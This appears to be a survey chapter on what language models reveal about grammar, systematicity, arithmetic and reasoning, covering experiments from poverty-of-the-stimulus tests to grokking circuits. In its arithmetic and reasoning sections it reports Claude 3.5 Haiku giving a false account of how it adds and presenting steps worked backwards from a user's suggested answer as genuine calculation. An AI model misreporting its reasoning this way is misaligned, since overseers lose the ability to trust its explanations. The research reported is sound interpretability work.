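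Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that, in a recurrent network trained to predict words, only a tiny number of units carried grammatical number over long distances. Such a network should struggle when one long dependency sits inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", it has to remember "keys" while also connecting "man" to "holds" past "cabinets". In 2021 the group reported that people and the network both made many errors in sentences of this kind, and that the overall pattern of errors was remarkably similar. But on the inner verb, people did better than chance while the network did worse. People therefore share the network's bottleneck but have some way around it that the network lacked.

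### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument about learning, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear too little language, and too little of the right kind, to work out their grammar from evidence alone, so they must be born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. A model trained on trillions of words does not refute this argument, because it learns from far more language than a child hears.

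The standard example is the English yes-or-no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who heard only simple sentences could conclude that one moves the first "is" to the front. That rule depends on word order alone, and it goes wrong with "The dog that is barking is hungry":

- Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"
- Moving the "is" of the main clause gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

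In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions like this. The children made various mistakes, but never the one the word-order rule predicts. Critics of the argument, including Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, replied that children hear the decisive sentences more often than Chomsky assumed.

Neural networks allow a direct test. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers on transcripts of adults talking to children. The networks predicted the words in this kind of speech well, but when they had to form questions, they behaved more as if they had learned the wrong rule than the right one. In the same year, Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported that a transformer could switch to the right kind of rule if it kept training on a small artificial set of sentences long after mastering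 them. This resembles the delayed generalisation on division problems. It means that a network with no built-in grammar can prefer the rule based on structure, although children do not need to hear the same few sentences many thousands of times.

A network's success would weaken the argument for innate grammar more than its failure would strengthen it. If a network without built-in grammar learned everything a child does from what a child hears, innate grammar would be unnecessary for the task, though children might still have it. If a network fails, the child must have some advantage over it, but that advantage need not be innate grammar. It could be a better memory, a better learning rule or the chance to see what people are talking about.

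### A child's share of words

Estimates of how much children hear vary widely, but 2 to 7 million words a year is a common range. A twelve-year-old has therefore heard between 24 and 84 million words. OLMo-2's main training covered about 4 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 3 trillion words, or

3,000,000,000,000 / 84,000,000 ≈ 36,000

times as many as even the more talkative households provide. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those words served to teach the model facts, programming and other things a child does not know. OLMo-2's grammar had mostly fallen into place by 10 billion tokens, but that is still about 90 times a twelve-year-old's total.

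The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, including a good deal of transcribed speech. The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, report that the first-round winners did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Presenting easy material first, as one might for a child, mostly did not help. A learner with no built-in grammar therefore seems able to acquire much of English grammar from a child-sized sample.

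This may not extend to children. Entrants could go over their text as often as they liked until 2025, when the rules set a limit of ten passes. The winning designs also learned partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hears only what came before. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better, which suggests that some made up for a shortage of words with extra processing.

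Children also have information that text leaves out. They hear tone of voice, see what people point at, and can ask questions. But they have to find the words in a stream of sound, while a text model receives them already separated. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on video and written transcripts of speech from 61 hours of recordings, made by a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and about two years. The network learned to match a number of words to the right pictures. Adding pictures hasn't yet made learning from text much more efficient. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry that used both images and text beat the organisers' baseline.

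*Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) proposes using language models to separate the parts of language that statistical learning can easily acquire from those that need a special explanation. This is much more useful when the models are trained on about as much language as a child receives. Grammatical agreement probably belongs in the first group, but it is still unclear where the structure of questions belongs.

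### Languages that nobody speaks

No known human language forms questions by reversing the whole sentence or places a verb ending by counting words. Chomsky also argues that a model that learned such languages as easily as real ones could not help explain why human languages are as they are, even if it learned English perfectly from as few words as a child hears. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull asserted that language models do learn both kinds of language equally easily.

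In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020), Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on sentences rearranged in ways that no human language uses. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, compared how quickly a model learns. They altered the 100 million words of the BabyLM collection in various ways and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on each version. These are some of the changes, applied to one sentence, with S standing for the verb ending:

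| Language | "She waters her small roof garden daily" |
|---|---|
| Ending in its usual place | She water S her small roof garden daily |
| Ending four words later | She water her small roof garden S daily |
| Reversed | daily garden roof small her waters She |
| Shuffled at random | roof She daily her garden waters small |

GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently. Random shuffling made learning hardest, as expected, since it destroys the information in the word order. The reversed and counting languages were much closer to English in difficulty. GPT-2 learned to place the ending by counting, but less well than when the ending came straight after the verb. This contradicts the claim that models learn both kinds of language equally easily. Mitchell and Bowers's result is compatible with this finding, because a network can learn a language less efficiently and still learn it in the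 end.

Tim Hunter (2025) objected to the most interesting comparison, between the first two rows. Linguists think that people follow rules about phrases, not counting. But in the first row the ending is right next to the verb, so GPT-2 may have preferred that rule because the ending was near. A fair test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the ending after a whole phrase, at a similar distance. Taiga Someya and colleagues found in 2025 that both transformers and recurrent networks learn a language more easily when nearby words are enough to predict the next one, which supports Hunter's suspicion. Models could still share a preference for nearby information with people, whose memory is limited, but it would not be a preference for grammar based on phrases.

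Experiments that extended the test beyond English have produced conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned the real version of a language more easily than its impossible versions, although some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of impossible language and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. All these experiments used a small model with a design from 2019, and the results clearly depend on which impossible languages the researchers choose. They do not support the idea that a transformer has the same learning biases as a child, but they do show that it learns some languages more easily than others.

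Ease of learning may not be the best thing to measure, because people can also learn impossible rules, as a kind of puzzle. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some invented rules that no language could have. Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, increased as people learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. Mitchell and Bowers had looked for a similar division in their recurrent network and found that largely the same weights handled the natural and the unnatural sentences. Nobody has yet settled whether larger models, which do keep grammar apart from reasoning, would process a counting rule as grammar or as a puzzle. Han and colleagues' method could test this by disrupting a model's grammar neurons and checking whether it can still count to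 the right place for the ending.

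## Combining known parts into new thoughts

Grammar lets people say and understand things that nobody has said before. Anyone who understands "The dog bit the man" also understands "The man bit the dog", even though men rarely bite dogs. Linguists explain this by compositionality, the principle that the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. Some philosophers think that thoughts have parts in the same way, and that neural networks are therefore poor theories of the mind.

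### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing our own language with learning one from a huge phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is a separate fact. Native speakers never have gaps like this. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.

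Sentences are systematic because they have parts. A speaker who knows that "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and that "loves" can stand between any two such phrases, can understand both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts must have parts too, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They extend the claim to animals, betting that we will not normally find one that can learn to pick the picture where a square is larger than a triangle but can never learn the reverse. On their view, the mind is a symbol system, which stores structured expressions and transforms them according to their structure.

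A neural network of the 1980s has no obvious way to represent one thing as part of another, because a connection between two units means only that one sends activation to the other. A network could therefore have a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John". Its designer might try units that each combine a person with a role, so that "John loves Mary" activates *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient* (the agent does something and the patient has it done to them). But this fails with two events, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The designer could add a unit for every combination, such as *John-agent-of-loving-Mary*, but would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

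Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be built to run a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. They argue that the symbols would then explain thought, and the network would explain only how the brain runs them. They conclude that a network is either a bad theory of the mind, because it isn't systematic, or not a new one, because it merely implements a symbol system.

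*Systematicity redux* (2009), which defends the challenge, acknowledges that some critics deny that thought is systematic at all. One can also question the standard of explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn want the architecture to guarantee systematicity, so a network that happens to be systematic after the right training would not be enough. But a programmer could easily write a symbolic program with a rule that lets only "John" come before "loves". Symbol systems are systematic only if their rules are general, and that is a further assumption about the mind.

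### Binding a filler to a role

The mathematician and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky began to work out a reply soon afterwards. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a way to store who did what in a single pattern of activity. The dog and the man are fillers, and agent and patient are the roles they fill. Suppose we represent each by two numbers:

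- dog = (1, 2) and man = (3, 1)
- agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1)

If we just add the fillers, both sentences about biting give (4, 3), and the information about who bit whom is lost. Smolensky instead multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, which gives a small grid, and then adds the grids together:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as agent | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
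| Man as patient | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "The dog bit the man" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum: "The man bit the dog" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and we can recover the fillers from them. To find the agent in the first sentence, we multiply each row by the agent vector, add up the results and divide by 2 (the agent vector multiplied by itself). The top row gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the agent is (1, 2), the dog. The same steps applied to the second sentence give (3, 1), the man. Including the verb would require another role, and therefore longer role vectors.

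This method can also keep two events separate by binding the whole pattern for "John loves Mary" to the role of first event and the whole pattern for "Bill hates Sally" to the role of second event. But every level of nesting multiplies the number of units required.

Recovery is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise the fillers mix, and they mix more when their roles have similar vectors. Smolensky cautiously estimates that a network with 100 role units and random role vectors could hold about 13 bindings before the expected interference was as large as the right answer. The network gets gradually worse as it stores more bindings, whereas a computer with 13 memory slots would store 13 items perfectly and have no room for a fourteenth.

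Smolensky disputes that this is mere implementation. He thinks a network that only ran symbolic rules one after another would be as brittle as other symbolic programs. In his proposal, the network processes the whole pattern at once by satisfying many soft constraints, and symbolic rules describe the result only approximately.

Jerry Fodor was not persuaded. His *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) points out that Smolensky's vectors encode the same tree structures that symbolic theories use, which suggests that the explanation still depends on the trees. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had also objected that a sentence's parts are not really present in the network's representation of it. The word "dog" is on the page whenever "The dog bit the man" is, but its vector, (1, 2), appears nowhere in the grid for that sentence, and something that isn't there can't cause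 anything. This objection seems weaker, because a later layer of the network can extract the vector for "dog" by simple multiplication and use it. An intervention can test whether a particular network does this.

### New words and new structures

A language model's fluency is poor evidence of systematicity because its training text contains almost every construction in the language. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial datasets that deliberately omit particular combinations. The task is usually to translate each sentence into logical notation.

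Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of test. In tests of lexical generalisation, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the two were never combined in training. For example, the training sentences might use "otter" only as a subject, while the test includes "Mia saw the otter". Standard transformers get almost all of these right. In tests of structural generalisation, the structure itself is new. A network trained on "Mia washed the cup on the shelf", where "on the shelf" describes the object, might be tested on "The cup on the shelf broke", where it describes the subject, or on a longer chain of such phrases than any in its training data. Standard transformers fail almost completely on these tests.

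These failures may partly come from the tests. If descriptive phrases always come late in the training sentences, a network can learn to associate them with that position and then fail when one appears near the beginning. When researchers removed such accidental patterns without changing what the sentences meant, standard transformers did significantly better, so the first scores understated what the networks can do. But a learner that had understood what a phrase is would not have relied on its position, so the original failures are still evidence about what transformers learn by default.

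In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to teach a network to be systematic. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, replaces one big dataset with many small, randomly generated tasks. In each task, the network must work out the rules of a new miniature language from a few examples. For example, "tiv" might stand for a red dot, "mog" for a blue dot and "tiv sarn" for three red dots. If the network works out that "sarn" means "three times", it should respond to "mog sarn" with three blue dots. Because the meanings change from task to task, memorising them doesn't help, and the network does better by learning how to combine the words and rules in the examples.

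Millière and Buckner report that the trained network followed new instructions as accurately as people did, with similar biases and similar mistakes, including some that broke the rules of the language. The shared mistakes are some evidence that the network and people use the same procedure. They also complicate the systematicity argument, since people evidently do not always apply rules as a perfect symbol system would.

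Critics, including Goodale and Mascarenhas in 2023 and Woydt and colleagues in 2025, replied that the network is not truly systematic. It fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned, and its performance depends on arbitrary details such as which label goes with which meaning. It also can't go beyond the limits of its training tasks, for example by handling more repetitions than it was trained on. The critics conclude that the network is a very sophisticated pattern matcher.

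Millière and Buckner think this dispute depends on whether the goal is to model an ideal symbol system or real people, who are sometimes unsystematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept this as a reason to drop the ideal. They attribute many human failures to limited memory and attention, and note that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This suggests comparing how people and the network do when given more time. Someone who understands "three times" can presumably manage "nine times", slowly and with some counting. If the network still fails however much time it has, it lacks the rule, which the person has but sometimes misapplies.

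### How trained networks bind

A language model must keep track of which animal belongs to whom to follow "Alice has a cat and Bob has a dog". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models do this, on certain tasks, with what they call binding IDs. The model adds the same vector, or binding ID, to its representations of Alice and the cat, and a different one to those of Bob and the dog. Binding IDs occupy their own part of the model's activation space, so they do not overwrite the information about what a cat is. The model can then answer "What does Alice have?" by finding the animal with Alice's binding ID. If this account is right, swapping the two animals' binding IDs should make the model answer that Alice has the dog.

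This method only adds vectors, whereas Smolensky's multiplies them. Addition can work here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and doesn't need to fit the whole sentence into one pattern. The stickers would also solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's two-event problem, since John, loving and Mary could share one sticker and Bill, hating and Sally another. But the stickers would not show who loves whom, so the model also needs some record of roles. The circuits for subject-verb agreement suggest that models keep track of at least some grammatical relations.

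In 2025 Yiwei Wu and colleagues studied binding in a transformer that they had trained themselves. It had to follow variable assignments like those in a computer program:

1. a = 7
2. d = 4
3. b = a
4. c = b

To find c, the network must trace c to b, b to a, and a to 7, while ignoring d. A shortcut such as always picking the first number would often be right, and the network relied on shallow heuristics early in training before developing a general procedure. Specialised circuits use the network's vector space as addressable memory, storing a value in one place and retrieving it when another variable refers to it. Millière and Buckner describe this kind of variable binding as a cornerstone of symbolic computation.

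In 2025, Tang and colleagues analysed another transformer, which had learned to generalise compositionally on an artificial task. Some of its attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) pass on information about position, while others fetch the arguments that a function needs. Circuits like these are much better evidence than test scores because they show a procedure that doesn't depend on which words or numbers fill the slots. But most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

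### Who did what in the brain

Most comparisons of language models and brains use stories, in which sentences that differ in meaning also differ in their words. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) separated meaning from wording by writing six sets of 18 related sentences. (This is James Fodor, not Jerry Fodor.) One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of its sentences add details or replace a word, while others swap the roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. The swapped sentences have nearly the same words but describe a very different event.

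Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a powerful fMRI scanner, most of them four times. As Storrs and colleagues had done with pictures, the researchers checked whether the pairs that were similar in the brain were also similar in various models. Across all pairs, most of the models did about equally well, since different words were enough to tell most sentences apart. The 918 pairs within the six sets were harder. These are the average correlations with activity in the brain's language network:

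| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of its meaning | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that pairs the model treated as more alike tended to be less alike in the brain. The model that ignores word order makes this mistake with sentences whose roles are exchanged, because they contain the same words. The transformers made the same mistake to a lesser extent. The two models that explicitly record roles did best, as the researchers had predicted for the one with separate word vectors. Brain activity therefore seems to depend more on who did what than the transformers' sentence vectors do.

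But the best correlation is only 0.070, and what the scans measured is not entirely clear. When 502 other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, their ratings barely correlated with the brain activity. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, whereas the people in the scanner read them one at a time. In comments published with *When word order matters*, a reviewer adds that the match with the role-based models was clearest in the visual cortex and weakened elsewhere once the researchers controlled for visual activity, so some of it may reflect what the sentences looked like. But the ranking of the models stayed the same after this correction.

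The study is evidence that brains and transformers organise sentence meanings differently, but Fodor and colleagues emphasise that it doesn't show that transformers fail to represent roles. GPT-4's similarity ratings matched people's better than any other method did (a correlation of 0.838 on the harder pairs), and the researchers used GPT-4 to work out the roles for the model that came closest to the brain. They also compared brain activity with a single vector for each sentence, whereas a transformer can keep information about roles in the vectors of separate words.

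How neurons bind a role to its filler is still largely unknown. Each measurement in this study covered a cube of brain 1.6 millimetres wide, which contains tens of thousands of neurons or more, and the researchers analysed one three-second window per sentence. Sares's *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* describes more detailed research, in which individual neurons across the left hemisphere encoded grammatical features in a pattern that regional averages would hide. But finding neurons that respond to subjects doesn't explain how the brain connects "subject" with "director".

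The brain could represent agents and patients with separate groups of neurons, multiply the pattern for a noun by the pattern for its role, as Smolensky proposed, or add a fixed pattern that marks the role. In all three cases, swapping the agent and patient of a sentence would produce a different brain scan, but recordings of single neurons could help distinguish them. If the brain adds a fixed pattern, changing a noun from agent to patient should shift a neuron's activity by the same amount for every noun. If it multiplies, the shift should be larger for nouns to which the neuron responds strongly.

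### What is left of the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument no longer supports the claim that neural networks cannot represent structured thoughts. Smolensky showed how they could do it in principle, and some trained transformers now do it. The part of the argument about architecture has held up better, because nothing in a transformer's design guarantees systematicity. The same design can produce a general procedure or a set of shortcuts, depending on training. The lack of a guarantee is a defect in a theory of the mind only if the brain's design guarantees human systematicity, and people might also acquire some of it by learning.

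Wu and colleagues' network seems to fit the second option in the dilemma. It stores values, refers to them by name and looks them up, as an ordinary computer does, so it comes close to being a symbol system at Marr's algorithmic level. But calling this "mere" implementation omits the important fact that nobody built the procedure into the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory does not explain how a system could acquire symbols from examples, or why it would rely on shortcuts first.

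Large language models are harder to classify. Standard transformers can often put known words into new sentences, which a phrase book could not do, but they struggle with new structures, whereas a symbol system with general rules would handle both. They are therefore systematic to a degree, which the dilemma does not allow for. Millière and Buckner leave open whether such models have anything like a language of thought.

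Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network that only implements a symbol system offers no new theory of the mind. Such a network could still reproduce a mechanism of cognition. If the brain binds roles and fillers as a symbol system does, a network that learned to do the same would share the brain's algorithm.

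## Arithmetic and reasoning

Researchers understand how trained networks do arithmetic better than they understand how networks do any other kind of thinking. For one task, modular addition, they have worked out the whole algorithm. Modular addition is addition on a clock, where 9 + 7 = 4 because seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a "clock" of 113 numbers and found that it converts addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, adding 9 and 7 means turning 270 degrees and then another 210. The total, 480 degrees, is one full turn plus 120 degrees, which points to 4.

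The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for one step. A matching identity gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when turning back by c exactly undoes the two rotations, which happens only for the right answer. But the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as well. For 9 + 7, the answer 5 gets 0.87, and on a clock of 113 numbers a neighbour can get 0.998. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. A second hand that turns 150 degrees an hour is enough to separate the answers on a 12-hour clock:

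| Possible answer to 9 + 7 | Hand turning 30° an hour | Hand turning 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network used five frequencies, which corresponded to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full cycles over its 113 numbers. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but when they removed all the others, the network did slightly better.

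A person would probably count on from 9, or add the numbers to get 16 and take away 12, so the network performs the same computation as a person but uses a different algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that mechanisms for the same sums can also differ qualitatively among networks, depending on their training settings.

An orderly mechanism can also look messy to researchers who search for the wrong pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reported that networks turn modular multiplication into addition, although multiplication had seemed to need a much less tidy method. On a clock of 7 numbers, 2 is the same as 3² and 6 is the same as 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243, or 5 on this clock. The researchers found this simple pattern when they looked for rotations in the exponents instead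 of in the numbers.

### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, also occurred in the transformer that learned division.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the rotation circuit during training by measuring how well the network performed with only the circuit's five frequencies and how well it performed without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the circuit grew steadily, but the network still failed on new sums. It then shed the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly improved. The researchers attribute the shedding to weight decay,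 a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the rotation circuit, which works with smaller weights than the memorised list. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalised.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the complexity of networks trained on arithmetic. They removed detail in the weights that barely affected the loss, compressed the rest and recorded the file size. The file grew while a network memorised and shrank as it generalised, which makes sense because a list of answers gets longer with every sum it covers, while a rule does not. In networks trained without a regularisation penalty, the file stayed large.

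A network can contain the general method even when it seems to have learned nothing. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that scored only 0.40% because their training data contained so many wrong answers. The researchers used the rotation pattern in these networks' weights to build idealised networks that scored 95.8%. Test scores can therefore understate what a network has learned as well as overstate it.

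### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

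The model also uses the stored fact about last digits outside explicit sums. The fact was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the stored fact for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 as expected.

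The trace contains a memorised table of one-digit sums, which most adults also have, but no carried digit, so it does not show that the model adds like a schoolchild. The two methods should also produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. The model would get 85 if its estimate were too low, but it could also get 105 if the estimate were too high, and it could make such mistakes on sums that need no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their traces capture only part of what a model does, and that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

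In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a representation that could support both paths. In three mid-sized language models, the activations for numbers lie roughly along a helix, shaped like a spiral staircase. The position around the helix repeats, for example every ten numbers, which gives the last digit, and the height gives the number's size. Intervening on the helix changed the models' sums, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotation, much as the small network does. The number circles that Goodfire reported fit this account.

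*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less tidy description, a "bag of heuristics" like the one in Othello-GPT. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or with particular digits, and make some answers more likely. Together they usually favour the right answer, though no single neuron does the sum. This may partly describe the same mechanism in more detail, because many neurons that each cover a range or a last digit could together move a point along a helix.

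The word "without" in the title also seems too strong. In Marr's sense, a fixed set of rules that reliably combine to give the right sum is an algorithm, though an inelegant one. Its main weakness is that rules tuned to particular ranges don't extend to numbers of any length, as carrying does. Models can get around this by writing out the digits step by step, as we do on paper.

### Estimates and explanations in people

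People also have approximate and exact ways of adding. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages and tested them in both. People were slower at exact sums in the language they hadn't been taught in, but language made no difference to their estimates. This suggests that exact arithmetic relies partly on words. Brain damage can also impair exact addition but leave some ability to estimate. One patient could not decide whether 2 + 2 was 3 or 4, but consistently preferred 3 to 9.

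The resemblance to Claude's two paths is loose. Claude needs both paths to get the exact answer, but a person can use the written method without estimating. Human estimates also get less precise in proportion to the size of the numbers, so 50 and 100 are about as easy to tell apart as 10 and 20. Researchers could check whether a model's features for size lose precision at the same rate.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. They explain that a model learns to add in one way and to explain addition in another, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

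People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about causes, since outsiders who only hear about the situation offer the same explanations. The model's false account of how it adds therefore does not distinguish it from people. But a child who reports carrying the 1 on paper is usually right, and we can check the report against the written work.

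### Believable conclusions

A general method of reasoning has to work for any subject. Anyone who accepts "if A, then B" and "A" can conclude "B", whatever A and B are. Millière and Buckner contrast this with transitions that depend on particular content, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the".

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use both an intermediate step and a shortcut when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues traced one path in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas before the model answers "Austin", and another that skips this step. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model had not just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

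People's reasoning also depends on content. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Many people accept it because the conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since dogs also need water and are not flowers. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models show similar content effects. The models judged arguments more accurately when the valid conclusions were also the believable ones, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer.

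The models learned from text by people who make these errors, which weakens this similarity as evidence of a shared mechanism. Interventions are more informative. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work by Geonhee Kim and colleagues, who found a circuit for such arguments that works regardless of content. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when a valid argument has a false conclusion. Some psychologists similarly describe human content effects as a conflict between logic and belief, but nobody has found the corresponding circuits in the brain.

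Lampinen's group tested models that are now several generations old. The conflict that Kim and colleagues describe could persist in newer models, because they also learn facts and logic from the same text. It is uncertain how much of the effect remains when a model reasons at length before answering.

### Improbable answers and altered puzzles

GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 was part of a wider pattern. In *Embers of Autoregression*, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so GPT-4 must have relied partly on guessing what the message would probably say.

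McCoy's group repeated the test in late 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. It did much better, but still got 92% of likely messages right and only 47% of unlikely ones. Models in 2026 are far more capable, and those that can write and run a short program can avoid this difficulty. It is less clear whether the tendency persists when they answer without running code.

A related test alters a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this in 2024 with puzzles such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" In the normal alphabet the answer is *ijkm*. When they scrambled the order of the alphabet and showed the new order, people still did well, but GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in the new alphabet, rather than with seeing the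 analogy. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it solved the scrambled puzzles about as well as people did. A model can therefore fail an altered puzzle because of a different step than the one the puzzle was meant to test.

Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that models that solve advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But most of the experiments they cite as evidence are from 2023 and 2024, and some of the old failures have certainly gone. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. Testers have to keep writing new variations, because a published puzzle soon becomes part of the next model's training text.

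### Written reasoning steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes input for the next, as it does for a person working on paper. One might therefore expect the written steps to show the mechanism that produced the answer.

Millière and Buckner report evidence against this from Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues. In 2025 experiments, Kambhampati's group trained small transformers to write out the steps of a search before giving the solution to a maze. The validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Networks trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as the others, and better in some tests. Those steps can't have helped by describing the solution, so they presumably helped in some other way, such as by giving the network more computation before it had to answer.

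A commercial language model trained on ordinary explanations may use its written steps more faithfully than a small network trained on scrambled ones. But Lindsey and colleagues also found written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku that did not match its internal process. When a user suggested an answer to a sum too hard for the model, it worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate result, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. People do this too, such as students who have the answers at the back of the book.

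These findings show that written steps can be unrelated to the answer. How often this happens in the models of late 2026 is an open question, and it probably depends on the problem. If a calculation is too long for the model to do in one pass, at least some of the steps must carry information it needs.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematical results from 2026 have made it much harder to maintain that models reason well only on problems resembling those in their training data. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. According to djbinder, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models.

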